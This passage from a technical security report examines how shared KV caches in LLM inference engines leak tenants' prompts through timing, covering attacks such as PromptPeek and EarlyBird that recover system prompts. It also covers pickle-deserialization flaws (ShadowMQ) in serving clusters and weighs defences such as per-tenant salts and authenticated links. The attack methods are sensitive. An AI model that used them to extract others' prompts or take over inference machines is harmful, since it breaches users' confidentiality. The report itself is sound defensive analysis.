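Neither a block's key nor a tree's path records who sent the prompt. If the law firm and a competitor send the same contract, the engine computes the same keys for both. A matching key shows that the stored numbers are right for the text, but no component checks whether the competitor may use the law firm's block. Wu and colleagues attribute the sharing to the memory and computation it saves. They studied the engines from outside, so speed is an inferred reason for leaving the tenant out of the key.

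### What a faster answer reveals

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much prefix caching shortens the wait for the first token of an answer. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU running vLLM 0.26.0 and Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, a prompt with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was cached. These times come from the server's own counters and exclude network delays, which would make the difference harder to see from outside. In a test of another engine, llama.cpp, on an Apple M4 computer, the times for 781 tokens were 1,861 milliseconds without the cache and 173 milliseconds with it. The two engines share no code, so the difference comes from prefix caching itself rather than from something specific to vLLM.

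How much a tenant can learn from a fast answer depends on what they already know. Reconstructing a text they have never seen is the hardest task. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $L$ unknown tokens, a blind search could take up to $V^L$ guesses. If the cache reveals a match after every token, the search takes at most $VL$ guesses, because the tenant can recover the text one token at a time, as attackers could recover TENEX passwords one character at a time.

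A cache that matches only whole blocks makes this much harder, because the tenant has to get every token in a block right at once. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and blocks of 16, Addagada calculates

$$152{,}000^{16}\approx 10^{83}$$

possibilities. Real text is far more predictable than this assumes, and somebody might guess a standard contract clause in a few attempts. For ordinary prose, though, reconstruction probably remains impractical.

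An attacker can pick out a text from a list of known candidates with at most one request per candidate, and can confirm a single value with one request. If a bank's application inserts an eight-digit account number into otherwise fixed text, someone who knows that text has at most 100 million possibilities to test, whatever the block size, and far fewer if they know the digits that identify the branch. Checking whether the application has recently handled one particular account takes a single clear measurement. Larger blocks therefore do little to protect forms and templates, which often contain the most sensitive details.

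### What the published attacks achieved

Wu and colleagues built an attack called PromptPeek and tested it mainly against SGLang, running Llama2-13B on an A100. SGLang's scheduler moved waiting requests forward if they matched more of the cache, so the attacker could detect a match from the order in which answers came back, without timing each one. When the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, PromptPeek succeeded in 99% of cases on average, including partial recoveries. It succeeded in 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and in 95% with no prior knowledge. In one example with a known template, it recovered a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

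*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, usually called EarlyBird, that uses response times to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that an application's developer places before each user's text. Its average accuracy was 89.0%, and it needed about 111 requests for each token it recovered. The team verified the leak on open-source software that they ran themselves, and assumed a stable network connection.

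A third attack, InputSnatch, targets prompts that follow a template. Addagada reports that it extracted disease names with 62% success and symptom descriptions with 13.5% success, under realistic limits on time and request rates.

These percentages don't show which attack is most dangerous. EarlyBird's attacker started without the text, while InputSnatch's already had the template and needed only the missing field. PromptPeek's 99% includes cases in which it recovered only part of the input. A hospital might reasonably worry more about the 62% for disease names than about the 89.0% for system prompts. Attacks may also come to need fewer requests. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies reported impractically high numbers of requests because they focused on finding new attacks and did little to make them efficient.

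Some of these results no longer hold because the engines have changed. Addagada found that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts blocks of one token, which rules out token-by-token recovery in that version. Song and colleagues had proposed requiring a minimum number of shared tokens as a defence, but noted that a longer match saves more time and so is easier to detect. Attacks on such a cache need more requests but remain accurate.

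PromptPeek's signal depends on a scheduler that favours cached prompts. Serving requests in order of arrival removes that signal, but cached prompts still get faster answers. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM added an optional salt after the disclosure of a timing flaw, CVE-2025-46570. The salt helps only if operators use it, since vLLM by default still shares its cache among all callers.

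### How load, model size and hardware change the leak

Pennas and colleagues compared cached and uncached response times for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The gap widened with longer shared openings and larger models, and was negligible for the smallest model. Moving the same model from an A100 to a faster H100 narrowed the gap, because the newer chip takes less time to do the work that a cache hit skips. At high request rates the gap disappeared, because requests spent so long waiting in the queue that the time saved by the cache was no longer noticeable.

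Addagada also found that length matters. With a shared opening of 1,447 tokens instead of 2,119, the cache saved 65 milliseconds instead of 117.

A provider therefore can't show that a service is safe by testing it once under heavy load. The service may leak at night, when fewer people use it, and an attacker can choose when to send requests. Heavy load may even help an attack like PromptPeek, because a scheduler can reorder requests only when several are waiting.

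### A separate cache for each tenant

The most direct repair is to add the tenant to the key. In Addagada's design, called KVGov, the server derives a salt $\sigma_p$ for each tenant $p$ and mixes it into the first block's key:

$$\sigma_p=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(p),\qquad h_0=H(\sigma_p\,\|\,x_0),\qquad h_j=H(h_{j-1},\,x_j)$$

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret $K$, and $\|$ joins the two values. The salt in the first key affects every later key. The law firm and its competitor now get different keys for the same contract, so neither can match the other's blocks unless the hash function produces a collision. In a radix tree, giving each tenant a separate root has the same effect.

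vLLM takes its salt from a field in each request called cache_salt. The gateway should fill in this field from the identity it has authenticated and discard any value that the caller supplies. Otherwise a caller who learned another tenant's salt could read from that tenant's cache, much as callers who present the same image identifier share an entry. An operator who can't change the engine can get nearly the same isolation by having the gateway put a token unique to each tenant at the very start of every prompt. Pennas and colleagues used this method to build the per-user caches in their tests.

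A salt separates two groups of users only if the operator gives them different salts. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates its prompt caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by subscription. A law firm that acts for two companies in the same dispute may need to keep the teams working for them apart, but an organisation-wide cache doesn't separate them.

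Applications built on a provider's service have a similar problem. Song and colleagues point out that an application generally sends all its users' requests under the developer's single API key. The provider then treats all these users as one tenant. To separate them, the developer would have to identify each user to the provider, and the provider would have to include that identity in the salt.

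Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request in Addagada's test, so almost all of the overhead comes from lost sharing. The engine has to process and store a common opening separately for each tenant. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that giving every user a separate cache increased time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. In long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, it rose by 118%.

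These figures probably overstate the performance loss from a per-tenant salt, because employees of the same company can still share a cache. The loss also depends heavily on the prompts. In three collections that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between different users ranged from 9% to 63%. Pennas and colleagues built one workload in which users repeated each other's prompts but never their own, and separate caches produced no hits.

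Different tenants' salted entries still share the same GPU memory. If one tenant sends many long prompts, the engine may evict another tenant's blocks to make room, and the second tenant may notice that a prompt it has sent before now takes longer. That could reveal how busy the other tenants are, though not what they wrote. Giving each tenant a fixed share of memory would reduce this leak but leave some memory unused.

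### Salting from the point where prompts diverge

Many prompts open with long instructions that are the same for every tenant. Addagada proposes leaving those blocks unsalted and adding the salt at block $k$, where the private text begins:

$$h_j=\begin{cases}H(h_{j-1},\,x_j) & j<k\\[2pt] H(\sigma_p\,\|\,h_{k-1},\,x_k) & j=k\\[2pt] H(h_{j-1},\,x_j) & j>k\end{cases}$$

All tenants can then reuse the blocks before $k$. The blocks from $k$ onwards stay separate, because each of their keys inherits the salt.

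Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens in the A100 test are common instructions and 119 are private. The engine can reuse the instructions but has to compute the private part. Adding that part's share of the uncached time to the cached time gives an estimate of

$$32.8+149.6\times\frac{119}{2{,}119}\approx 41.2\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Full sharing would save 116.8 milliseconds and this arrangement saves 108.4, so it keeps

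$$\frac{149.6-41.2}{149.6-32.8}\approx 92.8\%$$

of the benefit. If only 1,500 tokens were common, it would keep 62.6%.

Addagada measured the timing leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in a simulation, which assumed that every hit takes 5 milliseconds and every miss 50. In the simulation, salting the first block cut the success rate of all three attacks from 100% to zero. Addagada acknowledges that both success rates follow from the simulation's design, so the case for the salt depends on the properties of the hash function. The 41.2-millisecond figure is an extrapolation that nobody has checked on a running engine. vLLM can't yet salt from a later block because its cache_salt applies from the start of the prompt.

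Other tenants can still test guesses against the unsalted part of the prompt. Addagada argues that this reveals nothing, since every tenant has the same text there. That is true of instructions the provider would be willing to publish, but not of one application's secret system prompt. The choice of $k$ also matters, because a private name in the last unsalted block is unprotected. If private text begins in the middle of a block, the salt has to cover that whole block.

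### Sharing only selected text

Three research systems try to decide automatically what tenants may share. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, marks every new cache block as private. Detectors then check the text in the background, first by matching fixed patterns such as email addresses and then, for harder cases, by using language models. SafeKV shares a block only after the detectors clear it, and makes it private again if other users' requests for it look like probing.

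CacheSolidarity records which user created each cached block, without examining the text, and lets a second user reuse it. If the second user's prompt departs from the first user's, the system flags the last block the two prompts share. After that, any user whose prompt reaches the flagged block can reuse only those later blocks that they created themselves. Common instructions stay fast for everyone, but repeated guesses at what follows them stop producing cache hits.

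*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shares any sufficiently long stretch of text that contains no token marked as sensitive, even if it isn't at the start of the prompt. Co-author Guanlong Wu was also the first author of the PromptPeek study.

| System | What still leaks | Result against attacks | Result for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Private text that the detectors miss, until the system stops sharing it | Attackers couldn't reliably tell hits from misses in over 94% of test periods | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of per-user caches |
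| CacheSolidarity | Secrets in the first block, and some correct first guesses | Protected 96.12% of prompts | Up to 30% lower latency than per-user caches |
| CachePrune | Private text that the detector misses, and whatever the remaining text implies | Attackers recovered no marked tokens directly and inferred 2.2% exactly from context | Time to first token up to 4.5 times lower than with no sharing |

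The speed results have different baselines. CachePrune was compared with a system that shares nothing between requests, even those from the same user. A separate cache for each user would already recover part of that gain, so the factor of 4.5 doesn't show how much CachePrune would speed up a service that uses salts. The test also sent pairs of prompts that differed only in their sensitive words, which gave the system plenty to reuse.

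SafeKV and CachePrune depend on their detectors to find private text. SafeKV's patterns caught fewer than 40% of the private details in its tests. The small language model that checks the remaining text was about 97% accurate on simple requests but only about 50% accurate on longer ones with more context. A large model did better on those, but SafeKV uses it only when the small model has low confidence. If the small model labels private text as safe with high confidence, SafeKV shares the block.

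Chu and colleagues' second line of defence, an alarm for probing, needs testing before anyone copies it. The alarm relies on the ratio of different users who reuse a block to the total number of hits, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a rise or a fall in this ratio triggers it.

Detectors of personal data may find the names and account numbers in a confidential contract but miss the price and terms, which can look like ordinary business text. CachePrune has a strict setting that treats everything a user writes as sensitive and shares only fixed instructions and outside documents. That would be the only safe setting for the law firm, and it is close to salting from the point where the user's text begins.

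CachePrune reuses stored values for text from the middle of other prompts. These values don't exactly fit their new context, so it recomputes about a quarter of the tokens to compensate. Its accuracy scores on two question-answering tests were slightly lower than without sharing (0.28 against 0.30, and 0.23 against 0.25). An ordinary prefix cache doesn't have this drawback because its stored values are the same ones the engine would have computed. Finding reusable text in a 10,000-token prompt took CachePrune 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with a time to first token of around a second.

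CacheSolidarity works without detectors and adds only 0.007 milliseconds per request, but an attacker's first guess can still succeed. If the attacker's first request contains exactly the right text, and nobody else has yet caused the system to flag that path, the request gets a cache hit. Pennas and colleagues estimate that this exposes 3.24% of prompts with secrets on average, but they used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to generate the guesses. An attacker who already suspects a particular account number doesn't need to guess well. CacheSolidarity therefore makes it much harder to reconstruct a prompt than to confirm a single value. Widely used templates are safer, because earlier users will usually have triggered the flag.

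CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when heavy load hides the timing difference between cache hits and misses. The administrator sets how much the response times must overlap before the protection switches off. In a ten-minute test with a 13-billion-parameter model, attacks no longer succeeded once this threshold reached about 60%. That value may not suit other models or traffic, and it doesn't account for signals such as the order of answers.

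The comparison between CacheSolidarity and SafeKV also needs some caution. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description because its code wasn't public, and their version protected 96.95% of prompts, slightly more than CacheSolidarity. In most of their speed tests, SafeKV's detector shared a single GPU with the main model. When the detector had its own GPU, SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity's speed. Pennas and colleagues conclude that services needing absolute security should keep users' caches fully separate, since both systems leave 3 to 4% of prompts unprotected.

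### Adding delay or clearing the cache

A provider could instead keep sharing the cache but delay every cached answer until an uncached one would have been ready, so that timing alone would no longer reveal a match. In Addagada's A100 test, that would mean holding a 32.8-millisecond answer until 149.6 milliseconds had passed. Users would lose the entire speed gain, though the GPU would still do less work.

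Variation in real response times makes the delay even longer. Chu and colleagues explain that some uncached requests are very slow, so the engine might have to delay cached answers to match those requests rather than the average. All users would then wait longer because a few might be attackers.

Random delays add less overhead but are easier to defeat. Addagada simulated noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which cut the success rate of a timing version of PromptPeek to below 1%. But the simulated gap between cache hits and misses was only 45 milliseconds. The gap on the A100 was 116.8 milliseconds, nearly six times the standard deviation of the noise, so one measurement would usually be enough to tell a hit from a miss. With a smaller gap, an attacker can take several measurements and compare the averages.

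Clearing the cache at the end of each session also fails to stop many attacks. In the same simulation, PromptPeek succeeded in 19.5% of trials and InputSnatch in 9.8%, because an attacker can send requests while the victim's session is still active.

### Caches that match by meaning

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. The software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $e(q)$ is the embedding of a new question and $e(q_i)$ that of a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer when

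$$\mathrm{sim}\big(e(q),\,e(q_i)\big)\ge\theta$$

where sim measures how similar two embeddings are and $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator sets. "Suggest a comedy film" and "Recommend a funny movie" could then get the same answer without running the model. Song and colleagues cite tests in which GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, answered 2 to 10 times faster after a hit.

A salt separates tenants in a prefix cache because the cache accepts only exact matches, and changing any part of a hash function's input gives an unrelated result. A semantic cache looks for the nearest embedding, so questions from two tenants with different salts can still match if their embeddings are similar. Adding the salt to the question's text wouldn't solve this, because it might barely change the embedding, or might distort the meaning so much that a tenant's own questions stopped matching. A cache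 that stores whole answers can still use a salt if it requires exactly the same prompt, because it looks up answers by key.

Timing reveals hits in semantic caches too. With GPTCache's default settings, Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy on one attempt and 95.4% after five. Addagada reports that InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of its targets across thirteen legal subjects. An attacker doesn't need the exact wording, so block size doesn't matter here. The stored answer may also repeat private details from the first user's question to the next person who asks something similar.

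Song and colleagues suggest removing private details from questions before the search, which added about 4% overhead in preliminary tests. This protects names that the software detects, but another user can still learn that somebody asked about a particular subject, and for a law firm the subject alone may be confidential.

Addagada recommends giving each tenant a separate index of stored questions, but hasn't tested this. If tenants share one index, the software has to exclude other tenants' entries before it looks for the nearest match. If it rejected them only after the search, a competitor's closely related question could displace the tenant's own stored question and turn an expected hit into a miss. That miss would reveal that the competitor had asked the related question.

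## Securing traffic between inference machines

A salt stops one tenant from matching another's cached blocks, but it doesn't protect those blocks when an engine sends them to another machine. An attacker who can read traffic on the link can copy the blocks, and one who can write to it may be able to send commands to the receiving machine.

### What passes between the machines

Providers spread a model over several machines mainly because it doesn't fit on one. A model with 400 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the KV cache takes up some of that.

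One way to divide the model is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of every layer. With two GPUs, multiplying an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ becomes two smaller multiplications:

$$xW = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$$

Each GPU computes one of the two terms, and the GPUs have to add their results before the model can continue. If this happens at least once per layer, a model with 80 layers needs at least 80 exchanges for every token it generates. A check that added 10 microseconds to each of those 80 exchanges would make a 500-token answer 0.4 seconds slower. Checking only once, when two machines first connect, would avoid this delay.

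Inference engines can send tensors and the messages describing them through different software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) explains that vLLM's older V0 engine sent tensors between machines through PyTorch Distributed but sent descriptions of them through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Other engines also use ZeroMQ for scheduling messages.

When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, the gibibyte of cache for the law firm's contract has to cross the network, which takes about 86 milliseconds at 100 gigabits a second. NVIDIA's *SGLang Multimodal* describes a setup that also has a separate worker to turn images into embeddings and send them on for prefill.

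### PyTorch's decision to leave out authorization

PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that PyTorch Distributed has no authorization or encryption for performance reasons, and vLLM's guide repeats this. It is the clearest documented example in current inference software of leaving out these protections for speed. The policy names three parts: c10d, which exchanges tensors; RPC, which lets one machine run functions on another; and TCPStore, a small shared store that processes use to find each other. All three carry out whatever work they receive, so anyone on the network can run code with the rights of the user who started PyTorch.

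The developers cite performance as the reason for omitting both encryption and authentication, but they give no measurements, and the two add different amounts of work. Encryption adds work for every byte, while a machine can prove its identity once per connection. The performance argument is therefore much stronger for omitting encryption than authentication, at least where connections stay open for a long time. It is weakest for TCPStore, which does much of its work at start-up, when a few extra milliseconds hardly matter.

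PyTorch's developers intend these features only for internal communication and say they don't consider the missing checks vulnerabilities. Responsibility for keeping strangers out passes to whoever builds on PyTorch, and then to the operator.

### What vLLM inherits

All traffic between machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default. vLLM's developers warn that this includes PyTorch Distributed, KV cache transfers, and messages between the parts of a model split across machines, and they tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

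By default, KV cache transfers use 127.0.0.1 and port 14579, and the process that coordinates several copies of a model uses the same address and port 29500. Only programs on the same machine can reach 127.0.0.1, so these defaults are safe, but an operator who wants machines to communicate has to replace them. PyTorch's TCPStore service, however, listens on every network interface, so a server connected to both a private network and the internet offers the store on both.

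vLLM's developers recommend setting VLLM_HOST_IP to a specific address. They also warn that libraries may open ports outside vLLM's direct control, so the operator needs a firewall as well. It should block every incoming connection except those to the API server's port, and admit only the cluster's own machines to the internal ports.

vLLM's own code once had a similar fault. From version 0.5.2 until 0.8.5, the primary machine in a cluster opened a ZeroMQ socket on all interfaces and broadcast to anyone who connected. OSV reproduces the developers' view that the broadcast data were of no use to an attacker, but a stranger's connections could slow the broadcasts or block them. The port number was random, so a firewall rule that blocked one known port would not have helped. A rule that blocked everything except named ports would have.

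### ShadowMQ

A program must convert an object into bytes before sending it to another machine. Python's built-in format, pickle, handles nearly any object because it also stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python follows while decoding. Whoever writes the message can therefore run code on the machine that decodes it, as explained by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

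ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenience function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on network sockets with no authentication. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text-based data format, that October. Oligo later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server. It published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

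Developers copied some of this code from other projects. A comment at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file says it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both engines. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, but Oligo doesn't show that vLLM's or NVIDIA's developers took anything from Meta. They may have chosen the same convenient function independently. This matters for prevention because a team that copies a file can follow the original project's security notices, while a team that makes the mistake independently has no original project to follow.

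Performance explains little of ShadowMQ and is at most an inferred motive for copying the code. Oligo argues that developers copy each other's code because the open-source AI community prizes performance and projects move quickly. In the statements Oligo cites, however, no developer gives performance as the reason for using pickle or leaving out authentication. Convenience probably accounts for the original code, and copying for some of its spread.

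The repairs differed even where the code was the same. Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed because the safer V1 engine replaced V0 as the default. But *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix V0 because they considered the repair invasive, V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they expected few clusters to use the affected setup. Operators who still run V0 across several machines therefore still have the flaw.

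V1 uses MessagePack (msgpack), a compact data format. The decoder in vLLM's *serial_utils* accepts pickled objects only if the operator has turned on VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION. An operator checking for ShadowMQ therefore needs to look at this setting as well as the engine version.

SGLang's repairs were incomplete when Oligo published, and researchers reported more flaws of the same kind in 2026. Two became public in March, one in the image-and-video module and one in the system that separates encoders from the rest of the model. CERT/CC reports that version 0.5.10 fixes both. Another, in the scheduler of the image-and-video module, followed in May. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) attributes its exposure to a default address of 0.0.0.0, which makes the scheduler listen on every network interface.

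The fourth flaw, in July, affected a backup system for models divided into specialised sub-networks called experts. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that SGLang's developers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but the setting that controls this, SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, still defaulted to true, though operators can set it to false. All four flaws require an optional feature, so a plain text service may not have them.

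How easily an attacker could use these flaws depended partly on which machine opened the connection. SGLang's broker waited for connections, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) includes CISA's assessment that somebody had already demonstrated an attack and that attackers could automate it. In vLLM's V0 engine, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and decoded what it sent, so an attacker had to control the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. In May 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation of that flaw and judged that attackers couldn't automate an attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165*.

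### Links that carry the KV cache

Mooncake moves KV cache blocks between the machines that run prefill and those that run decoding. vLLM's integration with it had two flaws of the same type in 2025. In the first, CVE-2025-29783, the integration passed bytes from the network to pickle with no apparent check on who had sent them, according to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*. The integration also opened sockets on all interfaces, and operators could not restrict them to a private network.

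According to the same advisory, the data that reached pickle came over a connection that the receiving machine itself opened, to an address in its own configuration file. This is less exposed than a port that decodes data from anyone who connects. The second flaw, CVE-2025-32444, affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) says that the vulnerable sockets themselves listened on all interfaces, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Neither flaw affected vLLM installations that didn't use Mooncake.

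Separating prefill from decoding is meant to improve performance, and it requires a network link, so Mooncake's link was open to the network by design. But the design didn't require the link to accept connections on every interface or to deserialize incoming data with pickle, and the advisories don't give speed as a reason for either choice. They give no reason for the missing access check.

LMCache, which stores KV cache blocks for engines such as vLLM, had much the same fault more recently. When it runs as a separate server, engines connect to it through a ZeroMQ socket without authentication. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the socket listens only on the local machine by default, but that LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, opened it on every interface.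 Operators who copied the example therefore lost the protection of the default. The project's official containers also ran the server as root, the user with full rights.

LMCache decoded one kind of pickled data before checking what type of message it had received. The LMDeploy engine similarly declared the type of object it expected but tested for that type only after decoding. As with Meltdown, even a correct check could come too late. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* points out that pickle would already have run any code in the data before the test.

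The table gives each flaw's status as of its latest notice. A patch may now exist even if a notice from May or July 2026 lists none. The entry for KTransformers, an engine whose scheduler also combined an open socket with pickle, comes from Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754* (2026).

| Software | Flaw | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 with JSON |
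| vLLM, V0 engine | CVE-2025-30165 | Not fixed; V0 off by default since 0.8.0 |
| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-29783 | Fixed |
| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-32444 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in 0.18.2 with message authentication |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed with msgpack |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | no CVE number | No patch in November 2025 |
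| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | No patch in May 2026 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | No patch in July 2026; pickle can be switched off |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | Fixed in 0.5.4 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Code changed from pickle to JSON |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Fixed in 0.5.6 |

Automated scanners may get some of these wrong. The GCVE record for CVE-2026-3059 lists version 0.5.10 as affected, but CERT/CC says that version contains the fix.

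### Is the private network enough?

PyTorch's developers treat the private network as the security boundary, and vLLM's maintainers relied on the same boundary when they left V0 unfixed. There are good arguments for this. The machines in a cluster often hold the same weights and work on the same prompts, so an attacker who controls one already has much of what they could get from the others. A firewall can also enforce the boundary without adding a check to every exchange between GPUs. PyTorch's developers also document the assumption, so a report that a stranger on the network can run code describes behaviour they have already disclosed.

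Some reports of such behaviour are disputed. One example is CVE-2024-48063, which concerns RemoteModule, part of PyTorch's distributed features. According to the Debian security team's page *CVE-2024-48063*, several parties dispute the report because PyTorch is meant to work this way. They agree about what the software does but don't consider it a flaw. Debian's team calls it a non-issue and thinks the report should probably be rejected, as a similar one, CVE-2024-5480, was. The same page still marks every packaged version as vulnerable.

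Researchers object that the network boundary often isn't where the operator thinks it is. Oligo searched the public internet for the distinctive opening bytes of a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of exposed sockets. Oligo says some of them clearly belonged to production inference servers. The count shows that sockets like these reach the internet in practice, but not how many inference servers were open to attack, because many other programs use ZeroMQ. The first Mooncake flaw is a stronger objection, because operators couldn't use the software's own settings to confine the affected sockets to a private network.

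A well-placed boundary does not protect against attacks from inside it. NVD describes vLLM's V0 flaw as an escalation point because an attacker who takes over the primary machine can use the flaw to take over the rest. An attacker may not need to break into a machine first. vLLM can offer a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs model-written code in a container with no network isolation of its own. vLLM's developers warn that if an operator enables the tool, code from a manipulated model might reach PyTorch's unprotected ports from inside the network.

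Anderson's rule about exemptions applies here. If machines on the private network don't have to pass a check, every one of them becomes part of the security apparatus, including any build server or monitoring tool that shares the network. Suppose $m$ machines can reach the internal ports and each has an independent chance $p$ of compromise in a year. The chance that an attacker gets at least one is

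$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p$ at 1%, that comes to 18% for 20 machines and 87% for 200. Real compromises aren't independent, because machines often share software and passwords, so these numbers only illustrate how the risk grows with the size of the trusted network.

The maintainers' argument is therefore strongest for a few identical machines that exchange tensors over a network used for nothing else. It is much weaker for a cache server that many kinds of program can reach in a company's general Kubernetes cluster. It doesn't justify pickle in either setting. The developers of Llama Stack, Max Server, LMDeploy and LMCache have all moved the affected messages to JSON or msgpack, which suggests the performance loss is acceptable, although none of the notices gives timings.

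### What each repair leaves open

Network isolation is the only one of the four repairs that covers PyTorch Distributed in its current form. It requires no software changes and can protect ports that the operator doesn't know about, provided the firewall blocks everything by default. But it doesn't stop harmful commands sent by a permitted machine. JFrog, the company that disclosed the flaw in the unpatched LMCache, advised that a firewall lowered the risk without removing it, because any host that could still connect could run code.

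Binding a service to one interface blocks connections through the machine's other networks. This takes little effort, and an operator can verify it by listing the listening ports. But a new version or a copied example can change the setting, and every host on the chosen network can still connect. Binding also doesn't protect a program that connects to another machine and decodes the reply, as V0's secondary machines did. Such a program has to verify the machine it connects to.

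For that, the machines need authenticated links. In the simplest arrangement, the cluster shares a secret key $K$, and the sender attaches to each message $m$ a tag

$$t=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(m)$$

The receiver recomputes the HMAC tag and decodes the message only if the result matches the tag that was sent. NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM with this kind of check. Checking the tag after unpickling the message would be useless. HMAC doesn't hide a message's contents, and an eavesdropper could resend an old message unless each one also carries a sequence number or something similar. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, also encrypts the link and solves both problems, but its effect on speed depends on the hardware and the amount of data.

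A shared key also doesn't tell the machines apart. In a cluster of 16, an attacker who takes over one machine can pose as any of the others. Giving each pair its own key prevents that, at the price of

$$\frac{16\times 15}{2}=120$$

keys to create and replace. Certificates, which give each machine a separate identity, need only 16. In both cases the attacker can still send whatever the compromised machine had permission to send, so the receiver should check the action too. A machine that runs prefill needs to deliver cache blocks, for example, but it has no reason to replace the model's weights.

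In LMDeploy, a web request could name the address the engine should connect to. According to HOL's analysis, ZeroMQ's authentication alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the engine would have authenticated to whatever address the request named. The engine also needs a list of machines it may connect to, taken from the operator's configuration.

LMDeploy's developers instead made it impossible for requests to run code. The engine now reads requests as JSON, checks them against the expected structure, and logs and skips any that don't fit. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-generated summary from a threat intelligence company, describes a similar fix in LMCache 0.5.6. LMCache's developers replaced pickle with a list of permitted MessagePack types, bound the example deployments to the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. They also changed the message format,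 so operators should upgrade engines and cache servers together.

A safe format doesn't restrict who can send valid messages. OffSeq's list of changes doesn't mention authentication, even though the flaw's official category is missing authentication. On 6 October, a GitHub user alleged that strangers could also read different tenants' cached data from LMCache without logging in. The maintainers hadn't confirmed this, according to The Hacker News. If the allegation is right, changing the format wouldn't fix the problem, because a request to read a block is ordinary data.

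Data that contains no code can also cause damage. Before version 0.30.0, vLLM could crash if it used LMCache's separate server and a request carried a malformed cache_salt. The receiver has to check each field's type and length before using it.

For most clusters, replacing pickle is the best first step, because an attacker who reaches the port can then use only the functions behind it instead of taking over the whole machine. Often this takes only an upgrade or a settings change. PyTorch Distributed has no such setting, so its ports need to be on the isolated network right away. Authentication takes the longest to set up. A team can start with the links that carry KV cache blocks, because these blocks contain customers' text in a form that another machine can use.

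## Checking access to shared memory and accelerators

Network isolation and authenticated links don't protect data that programs and devices exchange inside one machine. Developers speed up these exchanges by avoiding copies, but skipping a copy also removes a point where a component could have checked the transfer.

### What a copy costs

Two processes normally exchange data through the kernel. The sender's system call copies the data into kernel memory, and the receiver's call copies it out again. Suppose a client sends a vision model 32 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three 4-byte numbers per pixel. The batch contains

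$$32\times 1{,}024^2\times 3\times 4\approx 403\ \text{million bytes}$$

If the machine copies 10 gigabytes a second, each copy takes about 40 milliseconds, so the two take about 80. The law firm's 8,192-token contract fills only 32 kibibytes at 4 bytes per token, and copying it twice takes less than 7 microseconds. Avoiding copies therefore helps services that accept images, audio or video, and systems that move a large KV cache between devices. A service that accepts only text gains almost nothing from avoiding copies of its input.

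The operating system sets up shared memory by mapping the same physical memory into two processes. It checks permission when a process opens the region. After that, the processes read and write without calling the kernel, so an open region is a cached permission, like an open file. Similarly, direct device access lets a network card write into an accelerator's memory over the machine's internal bus, without the processor relaying the data or taking part in individual transfers.

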